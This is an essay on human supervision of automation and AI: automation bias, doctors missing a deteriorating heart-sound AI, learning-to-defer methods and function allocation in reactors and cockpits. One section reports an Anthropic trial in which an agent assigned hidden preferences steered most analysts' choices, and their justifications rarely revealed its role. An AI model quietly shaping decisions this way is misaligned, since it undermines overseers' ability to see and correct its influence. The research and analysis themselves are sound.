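People may also admit ignorance less often. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes a July 2026 study by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could say they didn't know. Those who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI chose "I don't know" far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

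### Doctors who didn't notice the machine getting worse

A machine that people have learned to trust may deteriorate in use, as Google's breast-screening software did when its scores drifted upwards. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six said unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

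The physicians' 58% accuracy in the last block is better than it looks, because the machine was wrong about every case and they could be right only by overruling it. Yet most never reported that the machine had deteriorated. They seem to have judged each sound separately without keeping track of how often the machine was wrong. They had also done worse than the machine at the start, when they would have scored about 90% by always following it.

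One group had to form a view before seeing the machine's answer, a commonly recommended remedy called cognitive forcing. It didn't improve performance. In the last block, this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the machine's answer first. With so few physicians, the gap may be partly due to chance, but the result doesn't support cognitive forcing.

The study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The machine also failed far more abruptly than most real ones do. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. This may have made the sounds harder to classify, but it was also a sign that something was wrong. If so few doctors report a sudden failure, they are unlikely to report a gradual decline more often.

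### Choices with no right answer

Sometimes a supervisor has no error to catch, because the machine is recommending one of several reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*

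Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to assess an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend it. They had to make four choices about method, each between two defensible options. One was whether to estimate the programme's effect on all the cooperative's farms or only on those that had enrolled. Suppose half the farms enrolled and the programme raised output by 5% on each of them. The effect is then 5% for enrolled farms and 2.5% for all farms, and both figures are correct.

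For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been assigned a preference. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the agent was told not to distort the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

| What the analysts did | Agent in favour | Agent against |
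|---|---|---|
| Chose a given option on method | 86% | 14% |
| Kept a position they had already taken | 94% | 40% |
| Recommended extending the programme to all farms | 54% | 36% |

The Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel reports that agreement on each choice ranged only from 81% to 92%, so the average was not the result of one unusual question.

The trial measures the agent's influence, whereas the heart-sound study measures missed errors. A heart sound has a correct classification, so the researchers could count how often physicians corrected the machine's mistakes. The farm choices had no correct answer to check against, so agreeing with the agent couldn't be counted as a mistake or disagreeing as a correction. The trial therefore can't show whether the analysts would have been more accurate without the agent. But because the agent's preference was random, it would have matched the analysts'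 choices about half the time if it had no influence. The 86% match shows that the agent's preference settled most of the choices, even if both options were equally good.

The influence on the final recommendation was weaker. In the main analysis the difference had a p-value of 0.069, above the usual cutoff, though TecnoAndroid notes that it was 0.037 without adjustment and that both tests were one-sided. By that point the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect and a threshold of 3% to 4% to compare it with, which left less to argue about. But the agent had already influenced the estimate. In the farm example, an agent that favours counting only enrolled farms leads to an estimate of 5%, above the threshold, while one that favours counting all farms leads to 2.5%, below it. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to extend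 or stop the programme from the agents' assigned preferences alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

As TecnoAndroid points out, people can follow a good argument without giving up their judgement, and the researchers had set the agents up to argue for one side. An analyst with no strong view loses little by accepting a sensible suggestion. It would also help to know how often analysts follow a persuasive human colleague. Their explanations afterwards are more worrying. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Someone reading their justifications to check whether a person made the decision would usually conclude that a person had.

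An influence like this could have a larger total effect than any colleague's, because a widely used model could bias the work of thousands of analysts in the same direction, while one analyst's preferences affect his own projects. Comparing the analysts' results wouldn't reveal the bias.

The agent may still have been worth using. Mediafax reports that the 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and that three of them made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it. They took 90 minutes, and six of them made serious errors. These 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show how much the agent helped.

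### What might keep supervisors effective

Institutions often treat a human reviewer as a safeguard without checking whether the reviewer catches anything. The American health agency AHRQ warns that review isn't always effective and consistent. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, make a similar point and call for designs that help people stay vigilant. A commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a clinician needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. These are sensible minimum conditions, and a reviewer who lacks them may be blamed for failures she couldn't have prevented. In both of the recent experiments, people were free to reject the machine's advice but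 lacked knowledge of the system, because nobody had told the physicians that the machine was deteriorating or the analysts that it had a preference.

**Practice without the machine** is Bainbridge's own remedy. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible, though a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults. Practice may help attention as well as skill. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people were better at spotting the machine's failures after doing the automated task themselves for ten minutes.

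The drawback is that people decide the practice cases, and they are less reliable than the machine. If the software finds one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in the German breast-screening study, radiologists who read a tenth of mammograms unaided would miss roughly one extra cancer in every 10,000 women screened. A clinic could avoid most of these misses by having radiologists practise on old mammograms, or by running the software after they have read the new ones unaided.

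Inserting test cases deals more directly with rare errors. Airport X-ray machines do this by adding images of guns and bombs to pictures of real luggage, then showing the screener whether she spotted them. Neely proposes that organisations do the same with AI by planting known errors, measuring how many the reviewers catch, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer to a person. By the formula for clean records, a reviewer has to catch 29 planted errors in a row to show with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than one in ten. If she reviews 50 outputs a day and one of them is planted, that takes about six working weeks.

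The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer may learn to spot only the planted ones. Somebody also has to make sure a planted error the reviewer misses never reaches a patient or customer. The method doesn't work for choices with no right answer. For those, an organisation could copy the Anthropic trial and vary the machine's preference at random, to find out how often its experts simply follow it. It could also have the machine argue for both options, although the trial didn't test whether that helps.

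Active roles are harder to get right. Fitts and colleagues wanted people to have active jobs because activity keeps them alert, and the result from Onnasch and colleagues suggests leaving the choice of action to the person. This gives up some of the machine's advantage on ordinary days, and it may achieve little if the activity is a formality. Bainbridge observed that operators who have to log readings can write them down without noticing what they are. The analysts also had an active role, but they mostly took the agent's advice on the five decisions they had to make.

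A machine can also monitor its supervisor, as cars do when a camera checks that the driver is looking at the road. This can stop drivers from reading their phones, but the camera can't detect whether they understand what they see. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track, with reminders that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After about half an hour, the car did not respond to an object in its path. Twenty-one drivers hit the object even though they had been looking at it, and many of them later said they had expected the car to avoid it.

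Automatic braking and the F-16's ground-collision system avoid this problem by reversing the roles. The person drives or flies, and the machine, which doesn't get bored, watches for the rare emergency. This keeps people in practice but gives up whatever the machine would have done better the rest of the time, so it suits tasks that people already do well.

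## Dividing the cases of one task between person and machine

A designer doesn't have to give a whole task to one performer. A task is made up of cases, and the performer who is better on average may be worse on some of them. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 X-rays to check for fractures. Most are clear, some are harder, and 100 are unusual, perhaps because the patient has a metal implant or an old injury. With invented error rates, the results might look like this:

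| X-rays | Number | Machine's errors | Person's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 (1%) | 28 (4%) |
| Moderate | 200 | 20 (10%) | 24 (12%) |
| Unusual | 100 | 30 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 57 | 67 |

Under the simple rule, the machine reads every X-ray and makes 57 errors, compared with the person's 67. If the person reads the 100 unusual X-rays and the machine reads the rest, the total falls to 7 + 20 + 15, or 42. The person never sees the other 900, so she can't overturn the machine's correct answers on them, as a checker can.

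The gain depends on her being better than the machine at the unusual X-rays. Each percentage point added to her error rate on them adds one mistake, and at a 30% error rate the split results in 57 errors, no better than the machine alone. The gain also depends on sorting the X-rays correctly before anyone knows the right answers.

### Handing over when the machine is unsure

Under deferral, a machine decides some cases and passes the rest to a person. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filtered out posts that were easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screened the rest.

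The classic rule for deferral comes from C. K. Chow, who worked in the 1950s on machines that recognise printed characters. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and handing the case to a person carries a penalty of c. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, and otherwise hand over. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and hands over anything in between. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes how errors fall as the machine hands over more cases.

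Chow's rule applies the same penalty, c, to every handover, so it doesn't account for which cases the person is good at. If c is 0.05 in the clinic, the machine's risk of error exceeds c on both the moderate and the unusual X-rays, so it hands over all 300. But the person makes 24 errors on the moderate ones, where the machine would have made 20. Compared with handing over only the unusual X-rays, total errors rise from 42 to 46, and she has three times as many X-rays to read.

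### Comparing the machine with the person

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the handovers also depend on the person's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, a machine is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule it would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patients are better off with the unsure machine. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased machine should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

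Mozannar and Sontag show that, to minimise errors, the machine should hand over a case when the person is at least as likely as the machine to be right. If a handover also has a cost, the person's advantage must exceed that cost as a fraction of the cost of an error. On the unusual X-rays her advantage is 15 percentage points, so handing one over is worthwhile if her time costs less than 15% of what an error costs. If she has time for only 40 of them, the clinic avoids about six errors instead of 15.

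Mozannar and Sontag also worked out how to train a neural network to follow this rule. A network that classifies X-rays has one output for each possible answer, and they add another for "defer". Each training example contains the X-ray, the right answer and the person's answer. Training raises the output for the right answer and, if the person was right, also raises "defer". With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs for the machine's best answer and "defer" become proportional to the machine's and the person's chances of being right. Suppose those chances are 0.70 for the machine and 0.85 for the person on an unusual X-ray. Dividing both by 1.85, which makes all the outputs add up to 1, gives 0.38 for the machine's best answer and 0.46 for "defer", so the network defers to the person.

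A simple model can't be accurate for every patient, so if the person never errs on one group, the model should be trained to fit only the others. It would be simpler to train the model by itself, estimate the person's reliability separately, and compare the two, but that model would be fitted to all the patients and might do badly on every group.

Finding the best combination is difficult, though. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, show that earlier methods can miss a division of the cases that would produce no errors. Even with very simple models, the search is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large problem. They offer an exact method for problems of moderate size and an approximate method for larger ones.

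### Calibration, data and time

Deferral by confidence works only if the machine's confidence is accurate enough. A machine is calibrated if it is right on 90% of the cases to which it assigns a 90% probability, and likewise at other levels. For deferral, errors in confidence matter only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. With c at 0.2, a machine that reports 96% when it should report 88% still makes the same choice, because both figures are above the threshold.

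Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, show that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities are wrong. If the machine is equally overconfident about everything, the clinic can raise the threshold. But if it is overconfident when it reports that a bone is intact and underconfident when it reports a break, a single threshold will let through too many wrong "intact" verdicts and send the person breaks that the machine had identified correctly. Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images.

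Learning to defer also needs a record of the person's answers on cases with known correct answers. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) lists the availability of such data as one of two main obstacles. The shortage is worst for unusual cases, where the data matter most. To estimate the person's 15% error rate on unusual X-rays to within five percentage points, the clinic would need her answers on about 200 of them, which would mean going through about 2,000 ordinary patients. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people's decisions show common trends. Pooling provides more data, but a rule trained on the average radiologist may send cases to one who is bad at them.

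A radiologist's error rate changes during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. They built a deferral system that learns how a person's accuracy rises and falls, then tested it on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. They simulated the radiologist, using the pattern from a study of trainees whose performance declined over each working day and partly recovered after the midday break.

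| Average AUC | Ordinary deferral | Deferral that allows for fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| General pattern of fatigue | 0.792 | 0.837 |
| Emergency department pattern | 0.774 | 0.807 |

The ordinary system handed cases over to the radiologist at an almost constant rate all day, while the new one handed over fewer as the radiologist tired. A hospital would probably gain less than these figures show, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. Both systems handed cases over, so the figures show how much it helps to allow for fatigue, but not how much it helps to hand cases over at all.

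Mou and colleagues also replayed real people's answers from a task in which they named everyday objects in small pictures. Allowing for changes in each person's accuracy raised the score by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three people, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations of the same task, most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern of those changes. Withholding all feedback on whether the person was right lowered the score by at most 0.36 points. If people tire predictably, a timetable may therefore work nearly as well as continuous monitoring. It also avoids keeping a running record of each worker's mistakes, which Mou and colleagues warn could be put to other uses.

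Each case the system hands to a person also adds to her fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy improves as she warms up and then declines as the work accumulates. The system has to plan ahead, because a moderately hard case it passes on at ten o'clock may cause her to make an error on an unusual one at noon.

### Cases that look the same

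However much data it has, a machine can hand over the right cases only if it can tell them apart from the others. Suppose it can't tell the clinic's unusual X-rays from the moderate ones. It must then hand over all 300 or none, and handing over all of them leads to 46 errors. If instead it can't tell the unusual X-rays from the clear ones, deferral can't help, even though the person is still twice as good at the unusual ones. On those 800 X-rays together, the machine makes 37 errors and the person 43, so the machine should keep everything, and the total goes back to 57 errors.

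*Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with the roles reversed, so that a person decides whether to hand each case to a machine. One example uses a four-by-four grid of equally likely situations, each with a correct number. The person sees only the row, and the machine's only input is the column. The correct number is always 40 in one row, so the person handles that row herself without error and hands the other three to the machine.

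| How the designer builds the machine | Average squared error alone | With the person |
|---|---|---|
| To do best by itself | 202 | 55 |
| To do best on the three rows it will receive | 268 | 5 |

A machine built to do best by itself has to compromise between the row that is easy for the person and the other three. Leaving that row out makes the machine perform worse alone but far better with the person, so the machine with the best individual record may be the wrong choice. However, the model assumes that the person knows how well the machine performs on every kind of case she can recognise, which the experiments on supervision give little reason to expect. Greenwood and colleagues say that when the machine decides which cases to hand over, their results apply to how a person should be trained. By the same logic, she should practise mainly on the cases that the machine will pass to her.

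Another approach has the person and the machine share every decision instead of dividing the cases between them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had a machine rule out the options it rated lowest in each decision and let the person choose among the rest. In their experiment, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players with the machine's help did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the machine alone. They couldn't choose an option the machine had excluded, which limited the harm they could do by overruling it. The margin over the machine is small and comes from one game, but it is notable because the machine was much stronger than the unaided players, and in that situation a person and a machine together usually do worse than the machine alone.

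### Errors that the machine never hands over

After the clinic divides its X-rays, the machine makes 27 of the remaining 42 errors, all on X-rays that no person reads. The worrying errors are the ones it made confidently. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from novel cases, which resemble little or nothing in the training data. A calibrated machine will report low confidence on an ambiguous case, but it may be confidently wrong on a novel one because it has had no examples to learn from where its usual cues don't apply.

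Most autonomous systems in aviation can't detect their own limits and alert a person, which Amy Pritchett considers a core design failure, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*. Radiologists in the German breast-screening study caught some errors that the software had not flagged, but only because they were still reading the mammograms it had tagged as normal.

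The clinic could have the person read a random sample of the X-rays that the machine was sure about. Reading 50 of the 900 would reveal only one or two of the 27 errors, so it would hardly reduce the total, but over time it would show whether the machine was getting worse. It would also keep the record of her performance up to date. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra handovers for this reason, because a system that rarely hands cases to a person can't detect when she has recovered from a bad spell.

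### Dividing by conditions

Designers can also keep a machine away from novel cases, including those it would get wrong with confidence, by deciding in advance where it may operate. Engineers call the conditions permitted for an automated vehicle its operational design domain, which can include road types, speed, weather and time of day. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, originally allowed them to drive themselves only up to 60 km/h, on roads that excluded pedestrians and cyclists and had a barrier between the two directions of traffic.

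Sorting cases by conditions is crude, since motorways have difficult moments and side streets have easy ones. But it doesn't rely on the machine's confidence, and a driver can know the conditions before setting off. It also lets a designer assign the machine the conditions in which evidence supports using it. Waymo's injury record, for example, is strong evidence for letting its cars drive on city streets like those they have already covered, but weak evidence for letting them drive in snow.

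The car still has to detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, and somebody has to be able to take over. Under the UN regulation, the car prompts the driver to take control and can start to stop itself if the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds. Some drivers in the takeover experiments needed more than 20 seconds. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must be able to stop safely wherever its permitted conditions might end.

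### Dividing by time

Control can also pass between person and machine during a task. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) describes how airline pilots usually control both the height and the direction of the aircraft during take-off, let the automation control height during the climb, often let it control both while cruising, and may take one back for the landing. He argues that designers should therefore decide "who does what and when". Engineers call a system adaptive automation if it changes the allocation itself in response to an event or the person's workload, as the F-16's ground-collision system does.

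Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating along the runway. Below a critical speed, called V1, the pilot should stop, and from V1 onwards he should take off and then make an emergency landing. He has only one or two seconds to notice the alarm, work out what has happened, decide, and pull back the throttles. The alarm may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms, so a pilot who can't tell the difference may hesitate.

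A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the right decision-maker changes. Suppose a computer would stop the aircraft at every alarm, while the pilot recognises every false alarm but sometimes hesitates and stops too late. Suppose also that a late stop does 50 times as much harm as a needless one. (A necessary stop costs the same whoever orders it, so it doesn't affect the comparison.)

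| Per 1,000 alarms | A tenth of alarms false | Half of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops by the computer | 100 | 500 |
| Late stops by the pilot that would do equal harm | 2 | 10 |

With plenty of runway left, the pilot should decide, because he might hesitate too long after only one alarm in 1,000. Just below V1, he might hesitate too long after 50 in 1,000, so the computer should decide even if half its alarms are false. Somewhere in between, he would hesitate too long after five in 1,000. If a tenth of the computer's alarms are false, the computer should decide at that point, but if half are false, the pilot should.

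Inagaki's full model also accounts for pilots misjudging the situation and for differences in the harm that wrong and late decisions cause. He concludes that the pilot should have authority when the speed is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. Between those speeds, the choice depends on the situation. Inagaki presents this as a proof that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. Because the proof is about a model, an airline would have to measure how often its pilots hesitate and how often its alarms are false before using it.

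An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" afterwards, so the pilot has to interpret it when there is the least time. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that improved displays didn't make decisions as accurate as switching authority between pilot and computer did.

Someone has to decide when to switch a task between person and machine. Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive automation in the 1970s, pointed out that anyone with enough attention to spare for instructing a machine could probably manage the task with little or no help. In an experiment by Harris and colleagues, tired people were also less likely to turn the automation on when they were supposed to. Yet Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, caution that people may not accept a machine that takes authority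 for itself. Switching too often can also cause problems. When Scallen, Hancock and Duley made a tracking task change hands every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, very short cycles disrupted performance.

The person and the machine can also work against each other. As an Airbus approached Nagoya in 1994, the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to continue the descent by hand without properly cancelling that setting. The autopilot corrected for his force on the controls as if it were a disturbance. He pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed.

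### People left with the hardest cases

Deferral tends to leave people with the difficult cases, as Bainbridge observed of automation in general. The clinic's reader would misread 6.7% of all the X-rays, but she misreads 15% of those she now receives. The machine misreads only 3% of the ones it keeps. A manager who compares her 15% with the machine's 3% may decide to give the machine her X-rays as well, although it would misread 30% of them.

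The new job may also make her less reliable. Difficult X-rays take longer and may tire her more, and she loses practice with ordinary ones, which show her how much healthy bones can vary. Her 15% error rate was measured when she read every X-ray, so the clinic has to measure it again after the change. If it has risen to 30%, she makes as many errors as the machine would, and paying her to read these X-rays no longer reduces errors.

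One remedy is to give her some easier X-rays too. The machine is better at those, so giving her 50, picked at random from the 900 it would otherwise have handled, would add about 1.4 errors. That is worthwhile if it keeps her error rate on the 100 unusual X-rays at least 1.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The same 50 can serve as the random check for mistakes the machine makes with high confidence.

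## Procedures for allocating functions in design

A designer planning a control room or an emergency service has dozens of functions to allocate, not a single task such as reading X-rays. The functions she gives to people must add up to a job that somebody can do, so she needs a procedure for allocating the whole set as well as a way of comparing people and machines on each function.

### Three ways of dividing the work

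Inagaki (2018) describes three traditional strategies. Leftover allocation automates whatever engineers can automate and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation gives each task to the person or machine that makes the system cheapest to build and run. Comparison allocation gives each task to whichever does it better, often using a Fitts list.

In an emergency call centre, leftover allocation might give software the address look-ups, the record-keeping and the straightforward calls, and give staff the callers who are incoherent, drunk or too frightened to speak. Staff may also handle these calls badly, because engineers left the calls to them only after giving up on automating them.

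Economic allocation can leave people with dull work because a machine would cost more. Inagaki illustrates this with Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on a conveyor belt in *Modern Times*. Economic allocation can also give one person unrelated tasks, since it assigns them only by cost. This makes it hard to remember who does what, so a call-taker may assume that the software has checked an address when that was her job.

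Comparison allocation assesses people's abilities only one task at a time. Suppose a call-taker gets 1% of addresses wrong when she has nothing else to do, and the software gets 2% wrong. If she also has to calm the caller, judge the urgency and watch the queue, her error rate might rise to 5%. The software should then take the addresses, even though she made fewer errors when that was her only task. Inagaki adds that people tire of a task they are good at if they have to do it for hours, which a comparison of abilities also leaves out.

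### The nuclear industry's method

Reactor designers have had a more thorough procedure since Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983), in *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, wrote one for the NRC. They found that earlier methods either needed tables of human performance that didn't exist or worked only for visible, physical tasks. An operator may study his instruments for ten minutes and then touch one switch, which tells an observer very little about how he decided. Their method therefore relies on expert judgement, but makes the experts answer a fixed series of questions:

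1. Identify the functions, without building a solution into the description.
2. Settle the mandatory allocations. A machine must do the work if conditions would harm a person, if the task is beyond human ability, or if law or safety policy requires automation. A person must do it if the law or a labour agreement says so, if automation isn't feasible, or if it involves basic policy, such as whether the plant should be producing at all.
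3. Rate the person and the machine on everything else. Functions with a clear winner go to that performer, and the team can split others into parts such as sensing, interpreting and deciding.
4. Check that what remains for people is a coherent job, and move tasks between people and machines if it isn't.
5. Test the whole allocation.
6. Revise whatever fails, and repeat.

A small team of engineers and human factors specialists allocates the functions, preferably chaired by an engineering psychologist who belongs to neither design group. The chair can overrule the majority but has to record the reasons. The first pass should take only a few minutes per function, because its result is a hypothesis for the team to test later.

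Checking the job matters because operators learn about a plant by running it. Pulliam and colleagues describe an automatic controller that keeps the coolant at a set level. If a small leak starts, the controller replaces the lost coolant from the reserves, and the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. He first tries to pump in more coolant from the reserves, but they are already empty. The controller may well have held the level more steadily than he could have, but this also made the leak harder for him to notice.

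To prevent this, the team looks for useful tasks that people and machines both do well and gives some of them to the operators. The operators are already on site and paid, so this can save money on automation. The tasks must not be trivial or demeaning. The team can also move tasks from the machine to the operators if they would otherwise know too little about the plant.

In the first pass the team accepts its best guess, but when it tests the allocations, it rejects any it isn't reasonably certain about. It checks whether operators can perform each function by itself, and then all of them together in every state of the plant. It also examines working conditions, cost, staffing and training, operators' knowledge of the plant, and job satisfaction. The cost check comes with a warning that when a project runs short of money, managers tend to cut training and simulators before hardware, which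 leaves the plant with a less capable crew than its design assumed.

Pulliam and colleagues didn't claim to have solved the allocation problem. They tried out the testing stage on the ventilation controls of an imaginary plant. A trial like this can show that a team is able to follow the procedure, but not that the procedure makes real plants safer.

### Price's matrix

Price, one of the method's creators, published its decision matrix more widely in 1985. Imagine a square chart on which human performance improves from left to right and machine performance from bottom to top. The simple rule needs only a diagonal line, with the machine getting every function above it and the person every function below. Price's matrix has more regions:

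| Region | Where it lies | What the designer does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the machine is unacceptable | Along the bottom | Gives the function to a person |
| Only the person is unacceptable | Along the left side | Gives it to the machine |
| Both are unacceptable | Bottom left corner | Redesigns the function, or keeps it only as a last resort |
| The machine is clearly better | Above the diagonal | Normally gives it to the machine |
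| The person is clearly better | Below the diagonal | Normally gives it to a person |
| Both are acceptable and there is little between them | Around the diagonal | Decides by cost, workers' preferences or experience with similar designs |

Always choosing the better performer does the most harm in the bottom left corner. A designer following that rule would choose a machine that fails 20% of the time over a person who fails 30% of the time, when they should be asking how to avoid needing either. Pulliam and colleagues place flying an aircraft in this corner as it was in the early days of aviation. Identifying aircraft from a Patriot battery in 2003 arguably belonged there too, and safe corridors for returning aircraft would have been one way to redesign the task.

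At the top right, both performers do so well that the choice hardly affects performance. Sorting objects by size at low speed is an example. The team gives operators some of these tasks to keep them informed.

The matrix has no numbers on it because each axis combines many qualities that Pulliam and colleagues thought nobody could measure on one scale. Two teams could therefore put the same function in different regions. A designer who counts failures could set stricter rules before the trial, such as treating more than one failure in 1,000 as unacceptable and ignoring any difference between human and machine failure rates smaller than a factor of two.

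Huang, She and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Framework for Human-Machine Function Allocation*, report that critics find existing methods hard to apply to new systems and say they settle on a solution too quickly and consider too few factors. Their alternative first screens out performers that can't do the job, then those that can't do it in the current situation, and scores the rest on criteria such as safety, workload and efficiency. In one example, with numbers chosen only for illustration, a person's suitability drops to 40 when time is marginal and to zero when it is inadequate. One of the sample screening rules gives decisions to people for safety reasons, which assumes that people are the safer choice when the procedure should be investigating whether they are.

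### Requirements for the whole team

In a 2014 review, the engineers Feigh and Pritchett set out five requirements for a good allocation. Each performer must be able to carry out each of its functions individually and all of them together. The performers must be able to work as a team without unreasonable effort. The division must suit how the work develops over time, and it should be a deliberate decision.

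Teamwork is easy to overlook when comparing the performance of people and machines. If software ranks emergency calls and a person chooses the ambulances, each must receive updates on what the other has just done. The extra messages and misunderstandings may outweigh the accuracy gained by dividing the work. Engineers who build the software first and then find something for people to do are not allocating the work deliberately. *Function allocation in complex systems* recommends making allocation an explicit stage early in design, involving the system's stakeholders, and basing allocation on evidence.

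American nuclear regulation already includes such a stage. NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing how a plant's designers handled human factors, has four phases. Idaho National Laboratory describes three elements of the first phase as crucial to starting a control-room upgrade: a review of operating experience, the allocation of functions, and an analysis of the operators' tasks. The current version dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for function allocation is a 1983 NRC report.

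*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC researchers looking for better procedures, started with 8,729 publications and kept 123. Over 39% described purely qualitative methods, nearly 25% described quantitative ones, and most of the rest mixed the two. Quantitative methods weren't significantly newer, so the field hasn't steadily moved from judgement to measurement. All the papers that discussed keeping people involved favoured changing the allocation during operation over fixing it in advance. Nearly all of these also recommended that people keep the decisions, on the ground that machines lack the necessary judgement. Their agreement doesn't show that this is true, and the bail and diagnosis studies found machines that decided better than the people they were compared with.

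*Function Allocation: Myths, Process, and Emerging Methods* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2025) reports initial findings from a similar review. It starts with whether the whole system must be automatic and whether it can be. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work between people and machines. These questions are a useful start, but the right response depends on which answer is no. Designers can compare people and machines when automation is optional. If a function must be automated but can't be, the 1983 method sends it back for redesign, because giving it to a person would be unsafe or illegal.

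Designers of new reactors can also leave a function to physics. In many existing reactors, the nuclear reaction slows down as the core gets hotter, with no help from people or computers. The NRC researchers describe how physics can share the work with automation and people when a tube bursts in a steam generator. Automation shuts the reactor down, operators isolate the damaged generator, and naturally circulating water cools the core. The cooling still depends on people, because a maintenance worker who leaves the wrong valve closed can block the circulation.

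### Flying with one pilot awake

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots. Some manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, so that long flights need fewer pilots. This looks easy when judged from a list of tasks, because the automation does most of the flying during that phase.

The European regulator, EASA, commissioned research into leaving one pilot on duty while the other rests, and published its conclusions in 2025. The research could not sufficiently show that, with today's cockpits, this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and has nobody to catch mistakes. Toilet breaks are also a problem, and a resting pilot who has just woken up may be too groggy to help.

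A task-by-task comparison would probably have missed most of this, because the second pilot does much of it by being there. EASA's conclusion doesn't prove that the arrangement is more dangerous, and a cockpit designed for it might do better. But the burden of proof is on those who want to remove the second pilot, and flying with only one pilot on board would be even harder to justify.

### Who should hold the tool

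Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, tested a division of work between a person and a robot arm at Delft University of Technology. The task imitated smoothing a damaged surface, such as an aircraft fan blade. Participants had to remove three dark rectangles from a screen by pressing a tool on them. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, but pressing on a clean area created new damage.

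The job has two parts, positioning the tool and applying force. By the Fitts list, the person should position the tool, which takes perception and judgement, and the robot should apply the force, which needs to be steady. All 26 participants tried four arrangements, in varying order:

| Who positions the tool | Who applies force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | About as fast and accurate as the person-and-robot combinations |
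| Person | Robot | Rated most useful and satisfying, with less physical effort than doing both |
| Robot | Person | More new damage than with the roles reversed, and the most frustration |
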